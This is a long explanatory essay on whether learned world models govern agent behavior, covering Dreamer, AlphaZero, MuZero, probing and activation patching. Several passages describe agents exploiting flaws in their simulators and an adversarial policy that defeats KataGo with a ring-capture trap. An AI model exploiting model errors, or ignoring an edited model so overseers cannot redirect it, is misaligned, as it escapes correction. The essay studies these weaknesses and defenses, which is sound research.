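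The last reply listed three large models that people built and can understand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No single person may understand all of such a system, but its parts have known purposes. These examples refute the claim, also made in the thread, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. They are weaker evidence about learned models, because people chose what each variable in a game engine would mean before writing the code that uses it, whereas a learned variable gets its meaning from training. As another commenter said, the problem is the "learning" part of deep learning, since a neural network with hand-designed weights can be readable too.

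In 2022, the commenter who gave these examples hoped that computers would learn to write such models, but thought program synthesis was in its infancy. Language models now write large programs with descriptive names throughout, though the names still need checking. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that language models asked to produce both the concepts and the program for a task can reach high accuracy with concepts that don't correspond to what is in the input.

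## Policies trained in a world model that act without consulting its predictions

A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. In several well-known systems, these predictions are used only while the policy, the network that maps a situation to an action, is being trained. The system doesn't compute them once the policy is in use, so even a readable, accurate and correctly labeled world model has no effect on what the system does next. Inspecting the world model then shows what the policy practiced on, which may differ from what it will do.

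### Planning and practice

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as

$$p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where *s* is the state of the environment, *a* the action, *o* the observation and *r* the reward. An agent that plans with it simulates many sequences of actions at each decision, takes the first action of the best one, then observes the result and plans again.

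The alternative is to run simulations in advance and use them to train a policy. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls a simulated sequence a rollout, to distinguish it from real experience. Training on rollouts is attractive when real mistakes can do a lot of damage, as in robotics and driving.

Researchers call both approaches model-based reinforcement learning, but they differ in how easily people can change the system's behavior. Oh points out that one world model can serve many tasks, because changing the goal doesn't require relearning how the environment works. A planner needs only the new goal, while a policy trained for the old goal usually needs more training as well.

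### How Dreamer learns and acts

Dreamer is a family of agents that practice in a learned world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its policy is called the actor, and another network, the critic, estimates future reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
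2. The world model learns from the stored experience. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, and a recurrent network keeps a summary of the past. From the summary alone, a dynamics predictor has to predict the latent state that the encoder will produce next. Other parts predict the reward and reconstruct the observation.
3. Starting from a stored state, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the actor chooses again, for 16 steps. The model doesn't need to generate images for this.
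4. The critic learns to predict the total future reward from each imagined state.
5. The actor learns to make an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less.

The encoder and the dynamics predictor adapt to each other, much as the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder do. One part of the loss trains the predictor to match the encoder, and another, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. If the encoder adapted too far, its latent states would be trivial to predict and contain little information. To prevent that, training stops penalizing the mismatch once it is below 1 nat.

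The total reward in steps 4 and 5 is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where *v* is the critic's estimate, *c* is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ sets the balance between the critic's estimates and the simulated rewards. At the last imagined step, *R* is simply the critic's estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward just beyond the 16 steps still counts for about 95% of its value. Only the critic can supply it, so the actor's long-term aims depend on a second network that nobody can read.

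When the agent acts, the computation is much shorter:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The recurrent network *H* updates the summary *h*, the encoder *q* infers the latent state *z*, and the actor π chooses the action in one forward pass. Hafner and colleagues describe this as acting "without lookahead planning". The policy uses the world model's estimate of the current state, which includes a memory of the past, but the agent doesn't run the dynamics predictor, the reward predictor or the critic to choose an action.

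### When the bridge is out

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its depot in 4 steps over a bridge or in 9 steps by road, and it loses one point per step. A planner simulates both routes in a world model and takes the bridge. A policy trained in the same world model also learns to take the bridge, with probability 0.98.

An engineer now edits the world model so that the bridge is out and a robot that tries to cross stays on the near bank. At the next decision, none of the planner's simulated crossings reach the depot, so the planner takes the road. The trained policy still heads for the bridge 98% of the time. In Dreamer, this edit would go into the dynamics predictor, which doesn't run when the agent acts, so the action probabilities would not change.

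The policy changes only with more training in the edited model. Suppose each imagined trip ends after 16 steps, so a failed crossing loses 16 points and the road loses 9. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log odds of choosing the bridge, and each update moves it by a tenth of the gradient of the expected reward. If *p* is the probability of choosing the bridge, the gradient is −7*p*(1 − *p*). Starting from *p* = 0.98, the robot needs about 80 updates to become as likely to take the road as the bridge. Starting from 0.998, it would need about 730, because the gradient is tiny when the policy almost never tries the road.

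More generally, we can test whether a model governs a system's behavior by editing only the model and checking whether the system does what the edited model implies. The trained policy fails this test, so the system as a whole is not transparent even though its model is.

A policy can pass some versions of the test without planning. If the bridge was out in some of its training simulations, the policy can learn to take the road whenever the robot's camera shows the gap. The engineer could then redirect the robot by changing its estimate of the current state. This works only for changes that the state can represent and that training covered.

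### Habits in animals and agents

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior. Rats first learn to press a lever for food. Then, with the lever removed, experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by following it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rats can't learn from the result. A rat that presses less than before is combining two things it has learned, that the lever gives this food and that the food is now bad, while one that presses just as much is acting from habit. Rats typically press less after moderate training, but often don't after much longer training. Experiments on people use the same design, with mixed results on whether long practice has this effect.

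For the robot, making the depot worthless in the world model would be closer to devaluation than the bridge edit is, because devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth and the bridge edit changes what an action leads to. A planner would then stay where it is to avoid the penalty for making the trip, while the trained policy would keep driving to the depot.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test of this kind for reinforcement learning agents. After an agent has learned a task, the reward changes in one place, and the agent gets new experience only around that place. An agent that makes good use of a world model should work out what the change means for its behavior everywhere else. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) traces the idea to neuroscience experiments on humans and rodents.

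Agents have often failed this test. MuZero, which searches a learned model before each move, did much better than a simple model-free method at driving a weak car up a hill, but still fell well short of ideal behavior. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the standard versions of Dreamer and its predecessor PlaNet performed almost as well as possible on the original task but failed to adapt to the change.

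These failures more likely came from outdated models than from agents ignoring their models, since MuZero and PlaNet both plan at each decision. The agents keep learning from stored experience, most of which still shows the old reward. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) addresses this by deleting old records that are close to new ones, and with this change an earlier version of Dreamer did adapt. Editing the model directly, as in the bridge example, removes the ambiguity about the cause, because we then know that the model contains the change.

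### Exploiting the model's errors

Training a policy in a world model favors behavior that the model predicts will score well, even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose 100 routes all take 9 steps, and the model's estimates of their lengths have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will average about 6.5 steps with 100 routes, and just over 5 with 10,000. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors. This affects planners too, but a planner can reconsider after each real step, while a policy keeps the mistake until someone retrains it.

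Longer simulations are less reliable because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the rest, about 85% of 16-step rollouts are correct but only 37% of 100-step ones. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

The best-known case of agents exploiting flaws in a world model comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained agents inside a simulation of a shooting game generated by such a model. Some agents learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, which didn't work in the real game. Making the simulation more random made its flaws harder to exploit.

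More recent results show how badly policies can transfer even when their world model comes from a successful agent. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents, froze their world models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21:

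| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each figure is an average over 20 games but comes from a single training run per agent. The new policies also did worse in 22 to 26 of the 26 games in an Atari benchmark, depending on the agent. The experiment doesn't show whether the new policies exploited errors, as in the shooting game, or just learned to play a game with the wrong physics.

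The models' errors were easy to see when an independently trained policy played inside them. The ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or passed through a paddle, but the simulations looked consistent when the agents' original policies played. Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may need to be accurate only near what its own policy currently does, because real experience keeps correcting it there. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus didn't get worse and STORM showed no steady trend, so their suggestion explains only part of the gap.

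An extra loss for errors around the ball improved the scores of policies trained in four of the five models by 5.8 to 12 points, though the best average was still only −1.0. A skilled policy is weak evidence that the world model is accurate. An inspector who watched the simulations to understand how the agent plays could see the ball disappear, even though the agent hits it reliably in the real game.

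*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings and so can't correct its world model with new real experience. It first learns the world model from videos of people playing Minecraft, then learns to predict the players' actions and rewards, and finally improves its policy in imagination. Two features of its training should limit how much the policy exploits the model's errors. First, the world model learns from a uniform sample of the recordings, while the policy copies only segments in which the player completes a task. A model trained mostly on successes could predict success too readily, which the paper calls "optimistic generations". Second, the last phase penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself, which keeps it closer to the actions people took in the recordings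 the model learned from.

### Results with and without planning

DreamerV3 shows that an agent can do very well without planning when it acts. On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames each, it outperformed MuZero, which does plan, with a fraction of the computation. When agents had about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero, which also searches before each move, did best. Hafner and colleagues note that EfficientZero resets levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples.

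Dreamer 4 had the harder task of finding diamonds without any practice in the real game. It trained on 2,541 hours of recordings and was tested in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an agent based on Google's Gemma 3 model. Training in imagination made it more successful and faster than the version that only copied people. These results don't measure how much planning would have added.

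Planning with a model this large would have been slow. On one graphics processor, it generates 21 frames per second, while the game needs 20 actions per second. If an agent simulated 100 sequences of 16 steps one after another before acting, choosing each action would take about 76 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this slowness as a trade-off for a model accurate enough to train a policy entirely in imagination.

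*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses one method to plan during play in one game and to train a policy in another. In Flappy Bird, the agent replanned after every action and got past 100 pipes in all ten test games, while two comparison systems with the same planning budget never got past more than one. In Atari Boxing, a policy trained in imagination improved on the cloned policy it started from in all three runs.

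Another experiment tested planning without feedback. A doorway sent the agent to one of two places at random, and the agent had to carry out a single 25-step plan without looking again. It reached the goal 37.3% of the time. If a plan suits only one destination, the agent arrives there only half the time, so an agent that can't revise its plan loses much of the benefit of having a model.

None of these comparisons isolates the value of planning, because the systems differ in many other ways. Some newer systems mix the approaches. Zidan and colleagues describe FutureX, a driving system that consults its world model only when a scene is complex enough. Anyone predicting what such a system will do also has to predict when it will consult the model.

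### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives this difference a general form. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers and then applies it. A commenter found the post's equations confusing and suggested a simpler version, which for actions amounts to

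$$\text{direct: } a(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{amortized: } a(s) = f_{\hat\phi}(s)$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward of an action. Training has already fixed the weights φ̂ of the network *f*, so the network doesn't compute rewards when it acts. By this definition, the planner in the bridge example is a direct optimizer and the trained policy is an amortized one. Millidge links direct optimization with model-based methods and amortized optimization with model-free ones. Dreamer doesn't fit this division because it trains with a world model but acts like a model-free agent.

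Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably safer than planners. With enough computation, a planner can find actions unlike any it has taken before. An amortized agent's behavior in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes, so it is likely to stay close to its behavior in training. If dangerous behavior is rare in the training data, a more accurate network should be safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability, and notes that developers can influence such an agent through its data as well as its reward. He is tentative about what future systems will look like, but expects mostly amortized hybrids. People seem to work this way too, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

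One commenter objected that a network might learn to do its own search. Millidge had discussed this in a postscript and thought it unlikely within a single forward pass, since search usually takes many repeated steps. The commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, and that the space of possible networks is large. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can appear to pursue a goal without any internal search. Millidge's argument about a single pass also applies less widely than it did in 2022, because language models now often write long chains of reasoning before answering, which spreads the computation over many passes.

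A second objection, which applies directly to Dreamer, is that developers can use more computation to generate more experience as well as to fit a fixed dataset more closely. Unless something restricts exploration, that experience will include the unwanted solutions that a planner would find, and the policy will learn them. Removing them from the data could be as hard as keeping a planner from choosing them. Dreamer's training in imagination searches for high-scoring behavior, so the policy can stay close to its training and still behave in ways that no person demonstrated. Dreamer 4 limits this by penalizing the policy for moving away from the cloned policy, but the training is still meant to improve on what people did.

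Other commenters asked why anyone should expect performance on familiar data to predict wrong generalizations, and pointed out that people can build a planner on top of an amortized model, as in AutoGPT, which runs a language model over many steps to reach a goal. Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. One comment cites research that compared training a language model to score highly on a reward model with generating many answers and choosing the one that scores highest. Optimizing too hard with either method makes the answers worse, but the decline follows a different curve in each case.

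Millidge's argument seems strongest as a claim about predictability in familiar conditions. The robot that keeps heading for the missing bridge is also staying close to its training behavior. If someone discovers that the goal is harmful, they can affect a planner's next action by changing the goal in its model, but a trained policy will keep acting as before until someone retrains it or switches it off.

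### Replacing a planner with a faster network

A commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth's post about labels, argues for keeping the planner because a system that spends most of its computation on inference and planning can match a neural network's performance with a much smaller model and simpler concepts. The drawback is that such a system is slower. Developers could distill the planner by training a fast network to imitate it, but the commenter thought this would probably help only up to a point and that it "reintroduces some alignment issues".

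The bridge example suggests two of those issues, though the comment doesn't list them. After distillation, editing the world model no longer changes what the system does. Like an inference network, the distilled network can also be wrong in rare situations, such as a missing bridge, and these errors add almost nothing to the training loss.

Millidge is concerned with how far a powerful search can take a system from its past behavior, while the commenter is concerned with whether people can understand the parts that produce the behavior. A planner with a small, readable model is easier to predict and correct, but its search is also more likely to exploit any mistake in that model or in its reward.

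Developers who deploy a distilled policy can keep the slow planner as a check. They can run the planner on a sample of the situations the policy meets, and again after every edit to the world model, and look for cases where the two choose differently. This would reveal the robot's problem before it set out for the missing bridge. But the check finds only cases where the policy departs from the model. If the bridge has collapsed and nobody has updated the model, the planner and the policy will both choose to cross it.

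## Search guided by neural policy and value networks

The delivery robot had only two routes, so a planner could simulate both. A Go player can have more than 300 legal moves, and the game has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so a planner can simulate only a tiny fraction of possible games. Programs such as AlphaZero use neural networks to decide which moves to simulate and to estimate who is winning when a simulation stops. Unlike Dreamer, they use their world model before every move. In Go, that model is the rules of the game, which are explicit and exact. Go programs are therefore a good test of whether an exact model and a lot of search can make up for a network's mistakes.

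### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a policy output, which gives each move a probability called its prior, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. Researchers often call these the policy network and the value network, even when they share most of their weights.

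Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations (800 per move during training). Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves through the tree of positions already examined until reaching a new one.
2. Use the rules to work out the new position. If the game is over there, the rules give the exact result. Otherwise the network estimates the value and gives priors for the next moves.
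3. Add that value to the running average of every move on the path.

In step 1, the program picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, *P* is its prior, and *N* is the number of times simulations have chosen it. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves with a high prior and few visits. *c*(*s*) sets the balance between the two terms. With the constants in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it starts at 1.25 and reaches 1.29 after 800 simulations.

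After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Training adjusts the policy output to match the visit counts and the value output to predict game results, so each round of search improves the network that guides the next round.

This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, but lost none of their 100 games.

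### A winning move that the search never tries

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives the first a prior of 0.99, and every position reached through it has a value of 0.6, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The second move wins the game immediately, but its prior is 0.01. A single simulation of the second move would reveal the win, because the rules would give it a value of 1.

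In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, an unvisited move starts with *Q* = 0. After 800 simulations of the first move, that move scores about 0.65 and the second scores 1.29 × 0.01 × √800, or about 0.36. The program therefore plays the first move without ever trying the second, which wins. It would first try the second move after about 2,200 simulations, compared with about 40 if that move's prior were 0.1 and about 56,000 if it were 0.001.

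KataGo, an open-source Go program that works much like AlphaZero, gives an untried move an initial value slightly below the average value of the current position, instead of 0. If the difference is 0.2, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 420 simulations. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the available moves so that it sometimes explores unlikely ones. But the noise applies only to the next move, so the search can still miss an important reply deeper in the tree.

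### How a wrong value spreads

An error in a position's value affects the average of every move that leads to that position. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging is safer than conventional chess search, which assumes best play by both sides and so can carry the largest error in the tree back to the current position. If 100 values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average is typically off by 0.01, while the highest is too high by about 0.25.

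Averaging doesn't help when the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a move leads into a trap that the network doesn't detect, so the network gives every position after it a value of 0.95, while a safe alternative has a value of 0.6. If the search finds the opponent's winning reply after 1,000 simulations of the move, and every later simulation of it scores 0, the move's average takes nearly 600 more simulations to fall below 0.6. The program would still play the move at that point, because it has by far the most visits. Ignoring the second term of the formula, the safe move would need about 1,600 more simulations to overtake it.

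*Search-contempt* (2025) reports a case from chess in which the network gave a lost position a value of 0.004, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the correct value was about −0.82. A search of only five positions therefore chose the move that led there. One move later, the network's estimate was −0.34, which was still too high. The paper's search method seeks out such positions during training so that the network can learn from them.

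Otherwise, these errors can persist, because the search that produces the training data relies on the same network. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested this on Connect Four and Chomp, checking the play against exact solutions. AlphaZero played both games well but didn't routinely play perfectly. Additional supervision during training brought it much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, which suggests that the usual training signal was part of the problem.

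### MuZero's learned rules

MuZero is the successor to AlphaZero that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. MuZero does all of this with a learned model:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function *h* turns past observations into a hidden state. The function *g* takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward, while *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. Training compares the rewards, policies and values predicted up to five steps ahead with what happened and what the search recommended.

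MuZero doesn't learn to predict the next board or screen, and its hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so nobody can read a future position from it. The search applies the game's real rules only when choosing the next move. Deeper in the tree, it can in principle include illegal moves or continue after the game is over, although the network soon learns to avoid moves that never occur in training.

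Despite this, MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. In Go, its play kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search leveled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

If the rules of Go changed, an engineer could edit AlphaZero's simulator, but MuZero has no written rules to edit. AlphaZero's search would immediately use the new legal moves and final scores, though its priors and values would still reflect the old rules.

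### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Each adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight simulations per move, and the trick no longer worked at 32. Search can easily correct this kind of mistake because the game ends right after the bad pass, and the final position can be scored exactly under the rules.

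The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. These are the win rates against the strongest KataGo network at the time:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
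| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures are based on 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 simulations per move, and that 10 million would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against the top bot on a public Go server, then won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

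Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would correct KataGo's mistakes in ten positions where, with 1,600 simulations, it had missed its last chance to win. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000. But these games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 simulations. The final version had trained against up to 131,072 and set deeper traps, with the average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture rising from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

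KataGo's simulations followed the rules exactly, and the rules imply that the ring can be captured. Someone who knew the rules and how many simulations KataGo ran would probably have expected it to save its stones. The mistake came from the network's priors and values, which the rules don't describe.

### Three attempted defenses

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations.

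Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In the second defense, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the one they then trained against it. The table gives win rates for newly trained adversaries that use rings:

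| Defended network | 4,096 simulations | 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% |

Between the tests in the first two rows, the developer added positions from the first row's adversary to KataGo's training. That adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, but a new adversary won 75% of its games. Training the new adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was built on, took 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

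The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, so it might have trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of top professionals. An adversary still won 78% of games against it with 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the more likely cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that uses this strategy.

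More search stopped some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round defense when that network used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. To judge the size of such improvements, Tseng and colleagues compared them with how quickly KataGo starts to beat a copy of itself as its search grows. KataGo needed more search against the strongest adversaries than against its own copy.

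Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the combined network lowered the attack's success probability from 70% to 24%. However, the games came from an existing adversary, and earlier defenses that had worked against existing adversaries then failed against new ones.

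### How much of the search a network can absorb

Training teaches the policy network to imitate the search, so some of the benefit of searching remains when the search is switched off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what planning contributes to MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Go on a small board. They set the score of an untrained policy to 0% and that of full MuZero to 100%:

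| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of look-ahead in training | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps mostly during training, by giving the policy better targets and producing more useful experience. Similarly, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well when it chose moves from the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. Planning can compensate for small changes in the environment if the model is good enough, they found, but planning alone doesn't make an agent generalize well to new situations.

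*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer to choose good chess moves without any search, using labels from Stockfish, an engine that does search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level play. So a network can learn enough from the results of search to beat most human players. It may do so partly by learning to look ahead internally, and researchers have found evidence of this inside chess networks.

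Search still makes the strongest programs much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is 1,762 Elo points stronger with 512 simulations per move. With that gap, the version without search would win about one game in 25,000. Whether Hamrick and colleagues' conclusion holds therefore depends on the task and on how strong a player one needs. Without search, a network also can't check its choice against the rules, so it can't correct even the simple passing mistake that KataGo avoided with 32 simulations.

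### How far the parallel with reweighted proposals holds

A policy network resembles a proposal distribution because both determine which possibilities the explicit model scores. In both cases, more computation eventually reaches every possibility with positive probability. But a search can return a confident value despite missing the decisive reply, just as the effective sample size can be perfect when the samples miss a whole region.

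But AlphaZero's search can leave out unlikely moves more completely than random sampling does. In the earlier example, the winning move had a prior of 0.01, and the search never tried it in 800 simulations. If the program had drawn 800 moves at random according to their priors, it would have had only a 0.03% chance of missing that move. The search concentrates its simulations on moves that already look good, which is efficient when the priors are right.

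Importance sampling weights each hypothesis using the written model's exact likelihood, whereas a tree search gets an exact score from the rules only when a simulation reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, the score comes from the value network, which is closer to a surrogate likelihood. Reserving some simulations for unlikely moves, as a defensive mixture reserves some samples for unlikely hypotheses, would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the search could try the right move and still reject it if the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

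In a game, an opponent can also seek out a network's mistakes. A proposal network that misses a rare region does little harm if the data seldom support values there, and usually nobody chooses the data to exploit the gap. KataGo's mistakes with rings were apparently so rare in normal play that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited them in the three years since its release. Their adversary then produced positions that led to these mistakes in almost every game.

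## Reading the inference network itself

Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's weakness without access to its weights. Researchers can also look inside a network, and inference networks are well suited to this. The written model defines the correct answer, and often the intermediate quantities too, so researchers know what to look for and can measure how far the network's values are from the correct ones. With most other networks, nobody knows in advance what the internal numbers should represent.

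### Probing and causal intervention

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce on the way from input to output. Probing means training a second, usually very simple model to predict some quantity from those activations. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

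Causal intervention means changing the activations and watching the output. In the most common version, activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue.

The alarm that also depends on room temperature shows why both are necessary. After an alarm, the exact probability of a fault is 0.051 in a hot room and 0.313 in a cool one. Suppose an inference network receives the alarm and a thermometer reading, and one of its hidden units is 1 when the room is hot and 0 when it is cool. A probe on that unit recovers the temperature with an R² of 1. But the later layers may not use the unit and may output 0.154 in both rooms.

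To find out, an engineer can switch the unit from 1 to 0 while the room is hot. If the network uses the temperature correctly, its output rises from 0.051 to 0.313. If the output stays at 0.154, the network represents the temperature without using it. A rise from 0.051 to only 0.2 would mean that the network underuses the temperature. The engineer can tell this only by comparing the output with the correct value from the written model.

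### Frequencies in prior-data fitted networks

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to seven PFNs, the networks that learn from simulated tables to fill in missing entries. They looked for a representation of how quickly a function varies with its input, because a Bayesian method needs this to decide how much a known value reveals about nearby values. They gave each network points from sine waves of different frequencies and probed its activations.

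A linear probe recovered the frequency with an R² of at least 0.95 in all seven networks. On a network with random, untrained weights, the linear probe's R² fell to 0.18, but a probe that was itself a small neural network still reached 0.99. A flexible probe can compute the frequency from a scrambled copy of the data, so its success is no evidence that the probed network has learned anything.

One of the seven was trained only on tables from random decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and contain no waves. The linear probe still scored 0.951, up from 0.089 before training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network of this kind must learn how fast its target varies, whatever its prior.

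They then patched activations from a run on wave B into a run on wave A and measured

$$\text{causal effect} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_{\text{patched}},\, \hat y_B)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_A,\, \hat y_B)}$$

where the *ŷ*'s are the network's predictions and MSE is the mean squared difference. The effect is 1 if the patched prediction becomes the one for B, and 0 if it gets no closer. In a larger version of the decision-tree network, they patched only the 16 directions, out of 192, that correlated best with frequency. (A direction is a weighted combination of activations.) The effect was 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions, so the network does use this information.

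Real tables have no known frequency, so for these the researchers patched the 64 directions along which TabPFN's activations varied most. In seven of eight pairs of datasets, this transferred 85% to 95% of the achievable effect. The result shows where the table's influence passes through the network, but not what those directions represent.

They also trained a decoder that turns one network's activations into a kernel, a formula for how strongly a function's values at two points are correlated. A standard statistical method can then make predictions from the kernel without the network. A kernel is much easier to inspect than a list of activations, but on five families of test functions, its squared error was 1.1 to 2.8 times the network's, so the kernel leaves out something that the network uses. The study also doesn't explain how the network computes the frequency. A network that uses the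 frequency can still depart from the exact posterior, and measuring that departure takes a comparison like Hülskamp and colleagues'.

### Belief states in transformers

A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The posterior over its current state is called the belief state. If the row vector *η* lists the current probabilities, and the matrix *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> gives the probability of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state, Bayes' rule updates the belief to

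$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. After 1, 0, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 with probability 1/4. A predictor that kept only the next-bit probabilities would lose this distinction.

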